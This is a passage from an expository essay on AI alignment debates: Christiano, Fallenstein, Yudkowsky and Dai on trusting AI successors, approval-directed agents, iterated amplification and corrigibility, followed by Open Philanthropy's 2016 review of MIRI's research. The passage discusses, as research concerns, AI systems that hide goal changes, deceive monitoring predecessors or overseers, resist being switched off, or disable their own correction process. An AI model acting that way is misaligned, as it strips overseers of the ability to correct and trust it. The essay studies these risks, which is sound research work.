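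Developers could also hold back small changes and release them together once they add up to 30%. In the meantime, they would work at the old speed instead of up to 1.3 times that speed, a loss of at most $1 - 1/1.3$, or about 23%. This figure leaves out the time needed to check each release. If checking took as long as development, a cautious project would run at half speed and fall behind its rivals. Christiano recognised that caution could cause unacceptable delays, but he thought people could hand this problem to AI as well, since an AI with human-level reasoning would also be as good as humans at assessing how reliable a system is.

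Christiano had another reason for thinking that ordinary testing would be good enough. A really dangerous bug would have to subtly change the system's goals while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and the system would then have to hide the change. Ordinary bugs seldom do this. A program that writes past the end of its allotted memory, for example, doesn't normally alter its own code in a subtle way unless an attacker has arranged it. He added that older versions of an AI could watch newer ones, and that people could monitor the calculation by which a system decides whether deception is worthwhile.

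This reply is stronger for programs that people write than for trained systems, whose goals can shift without a bug. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The two systems have different goals, although nobody made a programming error. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of parameters, which Salib thought nobody knew how to do. Monitoring a calculation about deception is difficult for the same reason.

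Fallenstein passed on a different objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI. Yudkowsky thought AI systems would probably be improving their own low-level workings before they reached human level, much as programmers already use compilers to write machine code. If so, the question of trust would come up before there was a human-level AI to answer it. Fallenstein doubted that this justified MIRI's current work, because people could probably handle the problem by keeping a small protected layer that only they could change. The theorem prover Milawa already worked roughly this way. Its users can replace its proof checker with a more powerful one if they prove that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one would have accepted, and a fixed part of the program carries out the replacement. Fallenstein did not think an AI acting freely in the world could rely on such a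 layer, since the design assumes a boundary between the AI and its surroundings.

### Standards of reasoning

Another objection is that mistakes about how to reason could become permanent. Designers decide, at least implicitly, which inferences an AI will accept. If they leave out one that humans accept, the AI may regard it as an error and design successors that reject it too. For example, mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, but the axioms cannot prove this. An AI that believed only what followed from the axioms would never adopt that belief, and it might see no reason to let its successors adopt it.

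Christiano expected any effective reasoner to get past this. He thought an AI trying to make correct predictions would tend to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produced them, in arithmetic as much as in laws of nature. In the Peano case, if the axioms are consistent, nobody will derive a contradiction from them, and that prediction has held so far. He also pointed to the history of logic and mathematics, in which people have argued over the rules of reasoning and changed them to fit the facts. He thought people's trust in themselves likewise rests on experience of how reliable they are.

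This is a good answer where feedback corrects mistakes in time, but Fallenstein worried about situations where it would not. Under Christiano's proposal, the first agent might have to check whether agents on the next three levels reason well about later agents, which are themselves designing the reasoning system for everything that follows. People couldn't follow most of that reasoning. They also couldn't observe a hundred intelligence explosions (in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable) and count how many went well.

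By Fallenstein's account, Yudkowsky was at first less worried about this. He imagined an agent that had proved fifty interesting theorems, with proofs that top mathematicians found correct and insightful after a month of review. He expected that such an agent could start an intelligence explosion and still have its original goals at the end, whether or not people wanted those goals. Fallenstein replied that proving theorems does not test every kind of reasoning the agent would need. For example, it does not show what the agent would do when a new theory of physics changes what its goals refer to, as when a diamond-making agent discovers quantum mechanics. The examples seemed to change Yudkowsky's mind considerably. Christiano thought the ability to make good predictions about the world covered these examples. He agreed that a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others,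 but he did not think this especially likely, and he expected the usual techniques to prevent it.

Humans might also fail in strange situations, but Fallenstein argued that an AI that passes the same tests is more worrying because natural selection is much better than human engineers at producing robust systems. Animals manage to live in cities, for example, and trees survive holes in their trunks. Human reasoning may be robust for the same reason. If so, an artificial reasoner could match people on every test and still break down more easily in a new environment.

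MIRI also answered the suggestion that real AI would avoid the Löbian obstacle by reasoning heuristically. Soares argued that heuristics approximating something unworkable probably won't work very well either. Self-referential sentences can cause trouble outside formal logic, as Christiano's sentence about its own probability shows, so Soares thought designers needed to know which kinds of self-reference were reliable.

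But the reply depends on what the heuristics approximate. An agent that treats its own judgement as fallible evidence is not approximating an agent that believes everything it can prove to be provable. Soares agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning probably would not run into the same problems, and noted that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI was trying to formalise that intuition, and its method of logical induction was a recent step towards doing so. The reply gives a good reason to study self-trust, but only a weak reason to think that the work must come before capable AI. Soares wrote that there were plenty of good reasons to think the problem might not need solving right away, though he did not count the use of heuristics among them.

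### The first agent

Christiano's assumption that the agent shares our values is harder to satisfy than it may seem. *The AI AI safety problem* (2020) makes a similar case for deferral by induction, arguing that a safe first human-level AI will not rapidly improve itself unless it can do so safely, so people have to solve only the first case. But the induction also requires each safe AI to produce another safe one, and good intentions aren't enough for that, because an AI that wants the best for people could still be overconfident and build an unsafe successor.

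Christiano dealt with this by assuming that the agent's beliefs were well calibrated, so that things it considers 99% likely happen 99% of the time. Such an agent is aware of the risks, but they may still be large. If it approves ten successors in a row at 99% confidence, the chance that all ten are good is about 90%, assuming independent errors. An agent that shared our values would weigh that risk as we would want, but an equally well calibrated agent with slightly different values might accept it when we would rather wait.

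The 2020 essay adds that an AI might find it easier than people would to keep its successors loyal, because its values may be much simpler than ours. An AI that shares human values would not have this advantage, because its values would be as complicated as ours.

Salib also thought that an AI might handle its successors cautiously even if no one taught it a theory. He argued that an AI capable of improving itself would often have reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten it just as a more capable AI might threaten people. He expected AI systems to recognise this danger before they could improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they could align the improved versions. This supports Christiano's claim that a good general reasoner would see the problem. But the AI in Salib's argument is protecting its own goals, and if those goals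 conflict with ours, a solution to successor trust would help it pass them on.

Fallenstein accepted much of Christiano's case. The 2014 reply describes a plan that starts with an agent that shares our values and reasons about as well as we do. The agent makes ten or twenty improvements of 30% each, for a total gain of about 13 or 190 times. Each old version keeps running to watch the new one for mistakes or thoughts about deceiving its predecessor. The final version then invents a method of decision-making reliable enough for faster and more radical changes. Fallenstein had not considered this argument before and thought the plan had a good chance of working, given a suitable first agent.

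Fallenstein added a condition that Christiano had not mentioned. The first agent must have a clean design that its makers understand conceptually, because otherwise an old version could not be confident that it was seeing everything relevant in the new one. This is hard to achieve with AI produced by training, the kind Christiano was trying to align.

The remaining dispute was over whether people could build such an agent in time and have good grounds for trusting it. Fallenstein worried mainly about how the agent would reason in untested situations, and Yudkowsky mainly about whether it would pursue the goals its makers had given it. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the goals were the main difficulty, but he was less convinced that research on stable self-modification had much to do with them.

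## Could aligned AI be built without the theory?

Christiano's argument about successors assumed an agent that already shared people's values and reasoned about as well as they did. Mostly between 2015 and 2017, he worked on how to build such an agent with ordinary machine learning. He published his ideas in about forty short posts on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. If the programme succeeded, people would have aligned AI without a theory of ideal reasoning. They could then give that AI the HRAD problems or leave them unsolved.

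Christiano did not think alignment itself could wait. In November 2016 he put the chance that people would build human-level AI from known techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works, at more than 10%, which looks cautious in hindsight. In that case, its makers would learn little along the way that could help them align it. He thought having the finished system might make alignment research several times faster, but would not show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand.

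### Doing what a person would approve of

People who worried about advanced AI usually imagined a machine that tries to bring about some outcome. Christiano proposed an agent that chooses its actions by asking how a person would rate them. In his example the person is called Hugh and the agent Arthur. For every action $a$ open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering $a$ at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

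$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{Hugh's rating of } a].$$

Arthur, the AI, doesn't need to know what Hugh, its overseer, ultimately values. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) gives the off switch as an example. An agent with a goal normally has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and MIRI's researchers had looked for modifications that would remove that reason. Arthur turns off when Hugh presses the button because Hugh would disapprove of anything else, and Arthur can predict this disapproval with even a rough model of a person.

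Mistakes should also do less harm than they would with a goal-directed agent, which has an incentive to hide an error in its goal from anyone who would correct it, even if the goal is only slightly wrong. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and Hugh will probably notice.

This approach could let builders defer HRAD because they would have to settle very little in advance. An agent with a fixed goal and a bad decision theory may never replace the theory, whereas Arthur would change how it makes decisions if Hugh approved. Taylor, who set out the case for both sides, also expected that an AI serving people's everyday wishes could avoid the problems of decision theory. She thought MIRI's senior researchers were wary because the idea was vague and the old confusions might return once somebody made it precise.

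One of Christiano's own examples suggests how they could return. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur accepts a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. Hugh could prevent this by rating a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour, say, 0.995, which is higher than the expected rating of 0.99 for crossing.

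But Hugh has to know that the ratings should work this way, and that knowledge is part of decision theory. So the overseer's instructions, rather than the machine's design, now contain the theory. People already know the answer for the bridge, but they might not for a game against a copy of themselves.

Arthur also takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so what they can do is limited by whichever of them understands less. For Arthur to do superhuman work, Hugh needs help, and Christiano wanted earlier versions of Arthur to provide it.

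### Two rounds of amplification

Christiano calls this way of helping the overseer amplification. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) outlined a version called ALBA. An expert trains a weak agent, and the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions. Those decisions help train a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI, where Christiano worked, describes the process in terms of tasks. Humans break a slightly larger task into pieces that the current AI can solve, and the results become training data for an AI that solves the larger task directly.

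Suppose people want an AI that summarises 400-page books, but nobody has time to read many of them. They begin by having a person summarise enough single pages to train a system, $A_0$, to do the same.

In the first round, the person gets a 20-page chapter and 20 copies of $A_0$. Each copy summarises one page. The person reads the results, asks follow-up questions and writes a summary of the chapter. This is slow, so the person does it only for a sample of chapters. A new system, $A_1$, learns from the sample to summarise a chapter directly. This training step is called distillation.

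In the second round, the person gets a book of 20 chapters and 20 copies of $A_1$, and combines the chapter summaries in the same way. From a sample of books, $A_2$ learns to summarise a whole book. The person never had to combine more than 20 short summaries at once, yet $A_2$ handles 400 pages, and a third round would reach 8,000. If $H$ is the human, each round has the form

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\bigl(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\bigr).$$

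A book can be divided into chapters and pages. Christiano was relying on the uncertain assumption that people could divide most intellectual work in a similar way, even though many tasks have no such obvious parts.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns to imitate the result. In amplification, a person with assistants takes the place of the search. Because the structures are so similar, Christiano thought researchers could already test some alignment techniques in AlphaGo Zero.

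In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra (2018) described the hope that an AI whose learned parts all came from this process would stay aligned and still match the best systems, provided that any parts nobody trained, such as search or logic, also preserved alignment. Christiano's slides from January 2017 also listed unsolved problems, including how to make learning robust and how to ensure that the person and the agent together outperform the agent alone while staying aligned. In *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of posts on the scheme, Christiano (2018) wrote that the intuitions behind it might be more important than the scheme itself.

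### A recipe for any AI technique

Christiano wanted a method for aligning whatever kind of AI turned out to work. In his slides, he starts from a "benchmark" AI and seeks an aligned counterpart that uses the same ingredients, is nearly as efficient, and remains so as the ingredients improve. If such counterparts existed, he thought, nearly everyone would be happy to use them. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI would gain influence.

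Christiano stated this aim more precisely in early 2017, in an exchange with Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, in the comments on Taylor's post about the dispute. For each research programme that might produce powerful AI, he wanted a recipe for using its hardware, model designs and training methods to build a competitive aligned system. He wanted the extra effort this took to grow more slowly than the programme itself. For example, if the extra effort is the square root of the original effort, a project of 100 units needs 10 more, or 10%, while a project of 10,000 units needs 100 more, or 1%.

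Dai expected alignment to add more overhead than Christiano did, because a system with a human controller or a complicated set of values at its core is harder to design, maintain and protect from attackers than one with a simple aim. Christiano granted that there would be some overhead, but saw no reason to expect 100% rather than 1%. Dai also pointed out that there might be a recipe for each of two techniques but none for their combination. Christiano planned to deal with one technique, then another, then the two together, starting with the combinations that developers seemed likely to use. He admitted that this was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions, so he too expected to need new theory, though not necessarily a theory of ideal reasoning.

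One commenter asked how anyone could justifiably trust a system smarter than its makers without a mathematical theory of why it is safe. Christiano suggested a system that people expect to be intelligent only insofar as it imitates intelligent human behaviour, and said they might see no reason to fear it, depending on whom it imitated. The commenter objected that such a system would be merely human, and Christiano acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one that could compete with the best alternatives.

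Christiano expected researchers to find either the recipe or a clear reason why no recipe could exist. One possible reason came from the example of translation software that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted score. A strong search may find text that exploits flaws in the judgement. He thought this problem could well be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

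Taylor described a more gradual failure. If alignment made algorithms weaker for many small reasons rather than one fundamental one, she expected this to become clear in under ten years. Researchers would make aligned versions of many algorithms, and each would turn out weaker than the original because it left out some source of power. They would also have good reasons to expect the same of further attempts.

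Christiano hoped that even a negative result would help by convincing AI developers to be careful with a dangerous line of research. Dai doubted this, because such a result would cover only a tiny fraction of possible designs and developers would assume that another way existed. Other commenters objected that nobody could yet say what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was, so researchers might not recognise failure until it was too late. Taylor answered that failing to clarify the idea would itself be a visible failure. The aim of finding aligned versions was vague but easier to test than HRAD's aim, since a critic could name a technique and ask for its aligned counterpart.

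### A wide target

Christiano was optimistic partly because he thought the first agent didn't have to be exactly right. In *Corrigibility*, he used "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claimed that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible.

An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its values, so it passes on any distortion in them, whereas a corrigible agent prefers successors that want what its overseer wants. Even if the corrigible agent is somewhat wrong about the overseer's preferences, it can tell that the overseer would want the error reduced. Suppose each round of amplification adds one unit of error. Without correction, ten rounds produce ten units. But if each new agent removes half the error it inherits, the total never exceeds two units, however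 many rounds follow.

This works only while the errors are small enough to leave the agent willing to correct them. Christiano recognised that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, and hoped builders could choose designs in which such changes were unlikely. An agent that defers only because it shares its overseer's long-term values would be a bad choice, because a slight error in its values would make the two adversaries. He also conceded that an agent that has learned to be corrigible might not stay so in unfamiliar situations. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them.

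Yudkowsky thought training would have trouble producing deference at all. He compared a deferential agent to an otherwise sane superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although it equals 3 × 17. Such a mind is possible, but almost everything else it learns undermines that belief, and he expected learning to undermine deference in the same way as an agent became more intelligent.

Christiano thought deference was an easier target, comparing it to breeding animals to be docile rather than to care about one complicated thing. He also argued that a smarter agent would be better at predicting what its overseer would object to. That is probably true, but an agent could also use such predictions to deceive the overseer. An approval-directed agent would use them to choose its actions, so his argument depends on whether training produces that kind of agent.

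Amplification makes this harder, because people train the agents on small pieces of work. In the book example, someone who sees only one page can't tell whether the finished summary will mislead its reader. Christiano's contest *Prize for probable problems* (2018) invited criticisms of his scheme, and Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

### Imperfect copies

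In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of amplification, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky 2018), which MIRI (2018) published on 19 May with Christiano's replies. He was excited that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, unlike a system trained to earn that person's approval. His main objection was that real imitations would be inexact and that the guarantee of trustworthiness might disappear quickly.

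He gave the example of a program for solving Rubik's Cube. Developers can run it to see whether it works, but they cannot easily check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not write a program that did this, and an imitation that differed only in having an IQ 5 points lower probably wouldn't either. But if developers know only that people can't tell the imitation from the programmer, its program might contain anything that people can't detect.

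Imitating someone exactly is also harder than outperforming them. A Go program that could pass for the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that could beat him, and a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that could imitate people faithfully would have to be superintelligent, so developers would need an AI they could trust before amplification started.

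Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He expected the copies to make plenty of mistakes and wanted to ensure only that none of them was working towards something harmful. In the book example, suppose that $A_0$ misses an important point on 1% of pages. The chance that all 400 page summaries are good is then

$$0.99^{400} \approx 2\%.$$

Copies could catch many careless errors like these by checking each other's work. But if $A_0$ left out whatever reflected badly on AI systems, all its copies would do the same, so checking one copy against another wouldn't help.

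Christiano proposed detecting harmful aims by having a smarter overseer, with some access to the agent's internal workings, examine what the agent does. The overseer would come from amplifying earlier agents, so each round would depend on the previous ones having gone well. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst, or for showing that it would never behave that badly. He wrote that if somebody convinced him either part was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

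Yudkowsky raised a separate problem about combining agents. He imagined workers who each live for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. They might together carry out a procedure that produces it, much as clerks could run a computer program by hand. But none of them would know what the procedure was doing, so their good intentions would have no effect on the result.

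Christiano accepted that combining good parts doesn't guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system is misaligned because something in it is optimising for a harmful end. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce harmful optimisation. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

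This answers the objection in principle, but it means the workers cannot solve a problem by running a powerful search whose results nobody understands. Machine learning gets many of its best results from that kind of search.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero was also less reassuring than it looked, because the rules of Go determine who has won and so give every round of training an outside standard, while amplification relies only on the judgement of the people and agents inside it. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He considered this good enough, because he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach adequate answers.

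In a related discussion, Yudkowsky argued that training a system for some behaviour produces that behaviour most of the time, with odd exceptions, and that a powerful system would create unusual situations that trigger those exceptions. Christiano proposed to keep training the system on whatever situations it produced. This fails if an error is irreversible, for example if the system disables the process meant to correct it. Christiano therefore needed a system that never makes such an error, even in the laboratory, and he hoped that it could do its job while keeping a wide margin of safety.

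Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme that ran about 20 times slower than its rivals, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly mean failure. They had earlier discussed a version that trains a million predictors, in the hope that at least one is honest, and tests them against real people wherever the predictors disagree. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thought. Christiano expected to need far fewer samples but had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons.

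Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce an aligned powerful AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, and admitted he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align an AI either. Christiano replied that most of these difficulties would also affect any approach based on MIRI's theories. He expected work on decision theory or logical uncertainty to help a little, but thought it amounted to procrastinating on the main problems unless people planned to give up large-scale machine learning.

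### Philosophical problems that might not wait

Dai's main objection would apply even if amplification worked. He thought aligned AI systems would face urgent philosophical questions, such as whether to merge with other AIs, how to bargain with them, and how to improve themselves safely. For example, an aligned AI would have to decide quickly what to do if rivals adopted a new technique with no aligned counterpart. Dai doubted that anyone could foresee and solve all such problems in advance. He also thought people knew very little about how philosophical progress works. People's opinions tend to diverge where they have no experiments or proofs to check their ideas against, as in politics and religion.

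Christiano thought an AI could preserve people's ability to settle these questions later without answering them itself. He and Dai discussed an example of Taylor's, in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a sealed environment for 100 years, gathers resources in the meantime, and then does what they ask. If they still have open questions, they can go back in for another century. Christiano argued that this plan requires the AI to understand what it means to keep people secure and leave them in control, but not to know the right theory of ethics.

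Dai replied that these ideas are hard to define too. An attacker might find a loophole in the AI's notion of security and get a message to the people inside. An AI can copy itself, spread out and redesign its own software to resist attack, but people in a box can't. The people might also fail at the hardest problems, or use their power before they knew how to use it safely. Christiano's point does make the task smaller, since judging whether somebody is physically secure is easier than settling ethics. But the AI would have to judge correctly for decades, against opponents that might be as capable as it was.

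Bargaining was their most detailed example. Christiano suggested that two AIs with equal influence could create an agent to secure control of their joint resources, and later flip a coin to decide who gets them. Dai answered that the coin flip could be much worse for one of them.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and the winner gets 99 and the loser 1. If one AI's satisfaction is proportional to its resources, the flip is worth the same as a certain 50 units. If the other's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, the flip is worth only as much as a certain

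$$\sqrt{99 \times 1} \approx 10$$

units. If the flip is what happens when talks fail, the logarithmic AI has more to lose and will have to accept worse terms.

Christiano thought the default was already something like a coin flip, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has either lost everything or gained enough to win a war outright. Dai then proposed a case with three equal powers, in which two could destroy the third only by joining forces, and the third could not ally with either. Christiano said this did little to raise the losses he expected from a poor understanding of bargaining. He wanted evidence that a particular problem would be harmful enough to justify working on it, while Dai wanted grounds for believing that no such problem would be harmful.

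### What a hurdle would cost

Christiano also argued that philosophical hurdles would not greatly reduce the value of alignment research even if Dai was right about them. He had already accepted in *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) that solving alignment only postpones the need for global coordination, because some later technology will be dangerous too. In the exchange with Dai, he treated philosophical hurdles as another such hazard.

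Let $P_1$ be the chance that society learns to coordinate before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and $P_2$ the chance that it does so before the hazard after that. In this model, alignment research makes no difference if society learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, since it can then hold the AI back. If there were no later hazards, the research would matter in every other case, so its value would be $1-P_1$. With a later hazard, the research helps only if society learns to coordinate after dangerous AI arrives but before the later hazard does, so its value is $P_2-P_1$.

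For example, let $P_1$ be 20% and $P_2$ 60%. Without a later hazard, alignment research is worth 0.8. With one, it is worth

$$0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4,$$

which is half as much. Christiano claimed that the loss would be no greater than this. In other words, if society has not learned to coordinate before dangerous AI, it has at least an even chance of doing so before the next hazard.

He thought philosophy would make even less difference in practice, because he and Dai both expected other destructive technologies anyway. Suppose those technologies alone would put $P_2$ at 70%, and a philosophical hurdle that arrives sooner lowers it to 60%. The value of alignment research then falls by one fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4.

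Dai thought the even chance was much too high. He read Christiano's earlier post as arguing only that AI could help with coordination as much as with creating destructive technologies. Lowering $P_2$ to 30% reduces the value of alignment research from 0.8 to 0.1.

His other reply was that philosophical hurdles, unlike destructive technologies, could put aligned AIs at a disadvantage to unaligned ones. Aligned and unaligned AIs would both want to prevent a technology that could destroy them all. But if aligned AIs must wait while people think about how to merge or improve themselves safely, unaligned AIs gain by going ahead without them and have no reason to join a pact to wait. The hurdle could therefore make coordination less likely as well as bring the deadline forward. Another commenter doubted this advantage, because unaligned AIs might also find it hard to work out what their own values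 imply.

Even on Christiano's numbers, the calculation doesn't show that philosophical problems can be deferred. If $P_2$ is 60%, there is a 40% chance that the hurdle arrives before society can coordinate, and preparing for it could be very valuable. Christiano thought such preparation was much less promising than alignment work, but the calculation doesn't show whether he was right, because it leaves out how much progress philosophers could make.

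### A limited first AI

Soares joined the exchange late with a plan for putting off philosophy. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares urged people not to attempt this with their first superhuman AI. He said they should instead build the least capable system that could stabilise the world situation, use it to gain a great deal of time, and then decide what to do with the future. People in these discussions called such a system a task AI. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky, too, was by then more optimistic about a task AI than about extrapolated volition for the first system. Dai wrote that if the plan was to gain time to work out human values at leisure, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought.

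One commenter pointed out that the system's authority would have to be limited in time as well as scope. If people spent a century discovering better principles for making decisions, an AI designed without them might be unable to understand instructions based on them, so it would have to let people replace it. Another commenter thought that a system with broad powers could also step aside, as long as it was trying to do what people wanted at the time and they wanted it replaced.

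Soares's plan deferred the question of what the future should be like, but not HRAD. In an interview that a reader quoted under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagined asking an advanced AI only for two identical strawberries on a plate. He said that getting it to do this without destroying the universe would be 90% of the work, "if not 99%". By that estimate, leaving human values until later saves at most a tenth of the work. The plan left some room for trained components whose reasoning nobody understood, but by Taylor's account, their makers would have to restrict what those components could do. Christiano hoped to make that restriction unnecessary.

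## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI find?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of MIRI's theoretical research to fund. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found the work unusually hard to judge, because it fitted no established academic field and few outsiders clearly had the background to assess it. They asked experts to review individual papers. After the review, the staff's impression was that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agent foundations agenda could do little to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research they might fund. They held their view of the agenda tentatively, and still gave MIRI $500,000.

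### Who read what

Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All five were HRAD work. It had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write.

| Item | Topic | Advisers and staff who reviewed it | External reviews | Reviews made public |
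|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* | Successor trust | 2 advisers | 1 | 3 |
| Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | Logical uncertainty | 2 advisers | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | 2 advisers | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | 2 advisers | 2 | 3 |
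| Logical induction, not yet written up | Logical uncertainty | Christiano and Dewey | 0 | 0 |

The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers, although the funder's breakdown accounts for only seven external reviews. No external reviewer assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who each wrote a review.

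Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, told MIRI in advance what each group would judge. The external reviewers would look at the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers would consider whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI. The external reviews are therefore evidence mainly about the quality of the work, while the four advisers and the funder's staff judged its relevance.

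Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda might make AI safer, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. At the end, he met for a whole day with Beckstead, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers to discuss their impressions.

Open Philanthropy published nine anonymous reviews of the three finished papers: all five by external reviewers and four of the six by advisers. Only three of the four advisers had given permission to publish. It did not publish the reviews of Kosoy's draft or of logical induction. It also left out its detailed reasons for doubting the agenda, which it planned to write up later. Outsiders could therefore check its opinion of the papers much better than its opinion of the agenda.

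### Relevance

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. Some also thought that versions of MIRI's research direction could be very valuable if somebody pursued them effectively.

The advisers strongly agreed that HRAD was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. On that view, HRAD was most promising if transformative AI came later or by another method. But one adviser pointed out that if AI reasoned by proving theorems, people would probably have longer to prepare, so the work would be less urgent. MIRI's answer depended partly on Soares's hope that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

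### Progress

Both groups of reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, and opinions on Kosoy's draft were very mixed. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy's staff compared the reviewed work with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more in that time.

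The comparison covers only the five items under review, not everything MIRI had done. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was otherwise very critical of MIRI, wrote in the discussion under Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016) that this made the comparison harsh. The comparison may also undervalue the work of stating a new problem precisely, since a well-stated problem can make its solution look easy.

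How much the reviews reveal about MIRI's progress depends on what reviewers would have written if the progress had been real. MIRI had warned beforehand that they were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, however good the work was. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence*, for instance, a 20% chance of a good external review. Suppose that 20% is the right figure if MIRI was making real progress, and that the figure would be 5% if it was not. Someone who starts out undecided and reads one unenthusiastic review should then lower the probability of real progress only to

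$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.95} \approx 46\%.$$

Four such reviews would lower it to about 33% if they were independent, but reviewers who all lack the same background aren't. The 5% is only an illustration, and a reader who thinks bad work almost never gets good reviews would still get similar numbers. Open Philanthropy reported MIRI's warning, but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

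### Praise for the proof checker

The external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like it immediately. The reviewer knew of no earlier demonstration of a general-purpose proof system in which programs could check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth, and considered this an important milestone. But it was not yet clear whether the method would work at scale, and the reviewer encouraged Fallenstein and Kumar to try it next on working software.

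The two advisers who read the paper were also fairly positive about it as technical work, and one thought it seemed the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both doubted that real AI systems would face the problem. One adviser agreed with Christiano's essay on Arbital, but added that anyone who considered the case "open-and-shut" had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

The same adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed. They thought its assumptions about future AI seemed somewhat less plausible than usual, but that the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions held. This review adds little independent support to Christiano's argument, because he was one of the four advisers and they discussed the papers with each other.

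The other adviser rated the work less promising than usual because they expected AI to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped. They thought that even an AI built on theorem proving might manage with a finite series of increasingly strong theories, or might improve some of its parts while keeping certain weak guarantees. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help, but he did not explain why.

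Soares also had a more modest aim for the paper, which was to encourage people who build proof checkers to make tools that could one day verify critical parts of an AI that changes over time. The advisers' doubts have less force against this aim, because engineers can prove things about some parts of an AI even if the AI doesn't reason by proving theorems. But the advisers were judging the paper as a contribution to a theory of reasoning, and better technical work would not have answered their main objection to it.

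### Two papers on logical uncertainty

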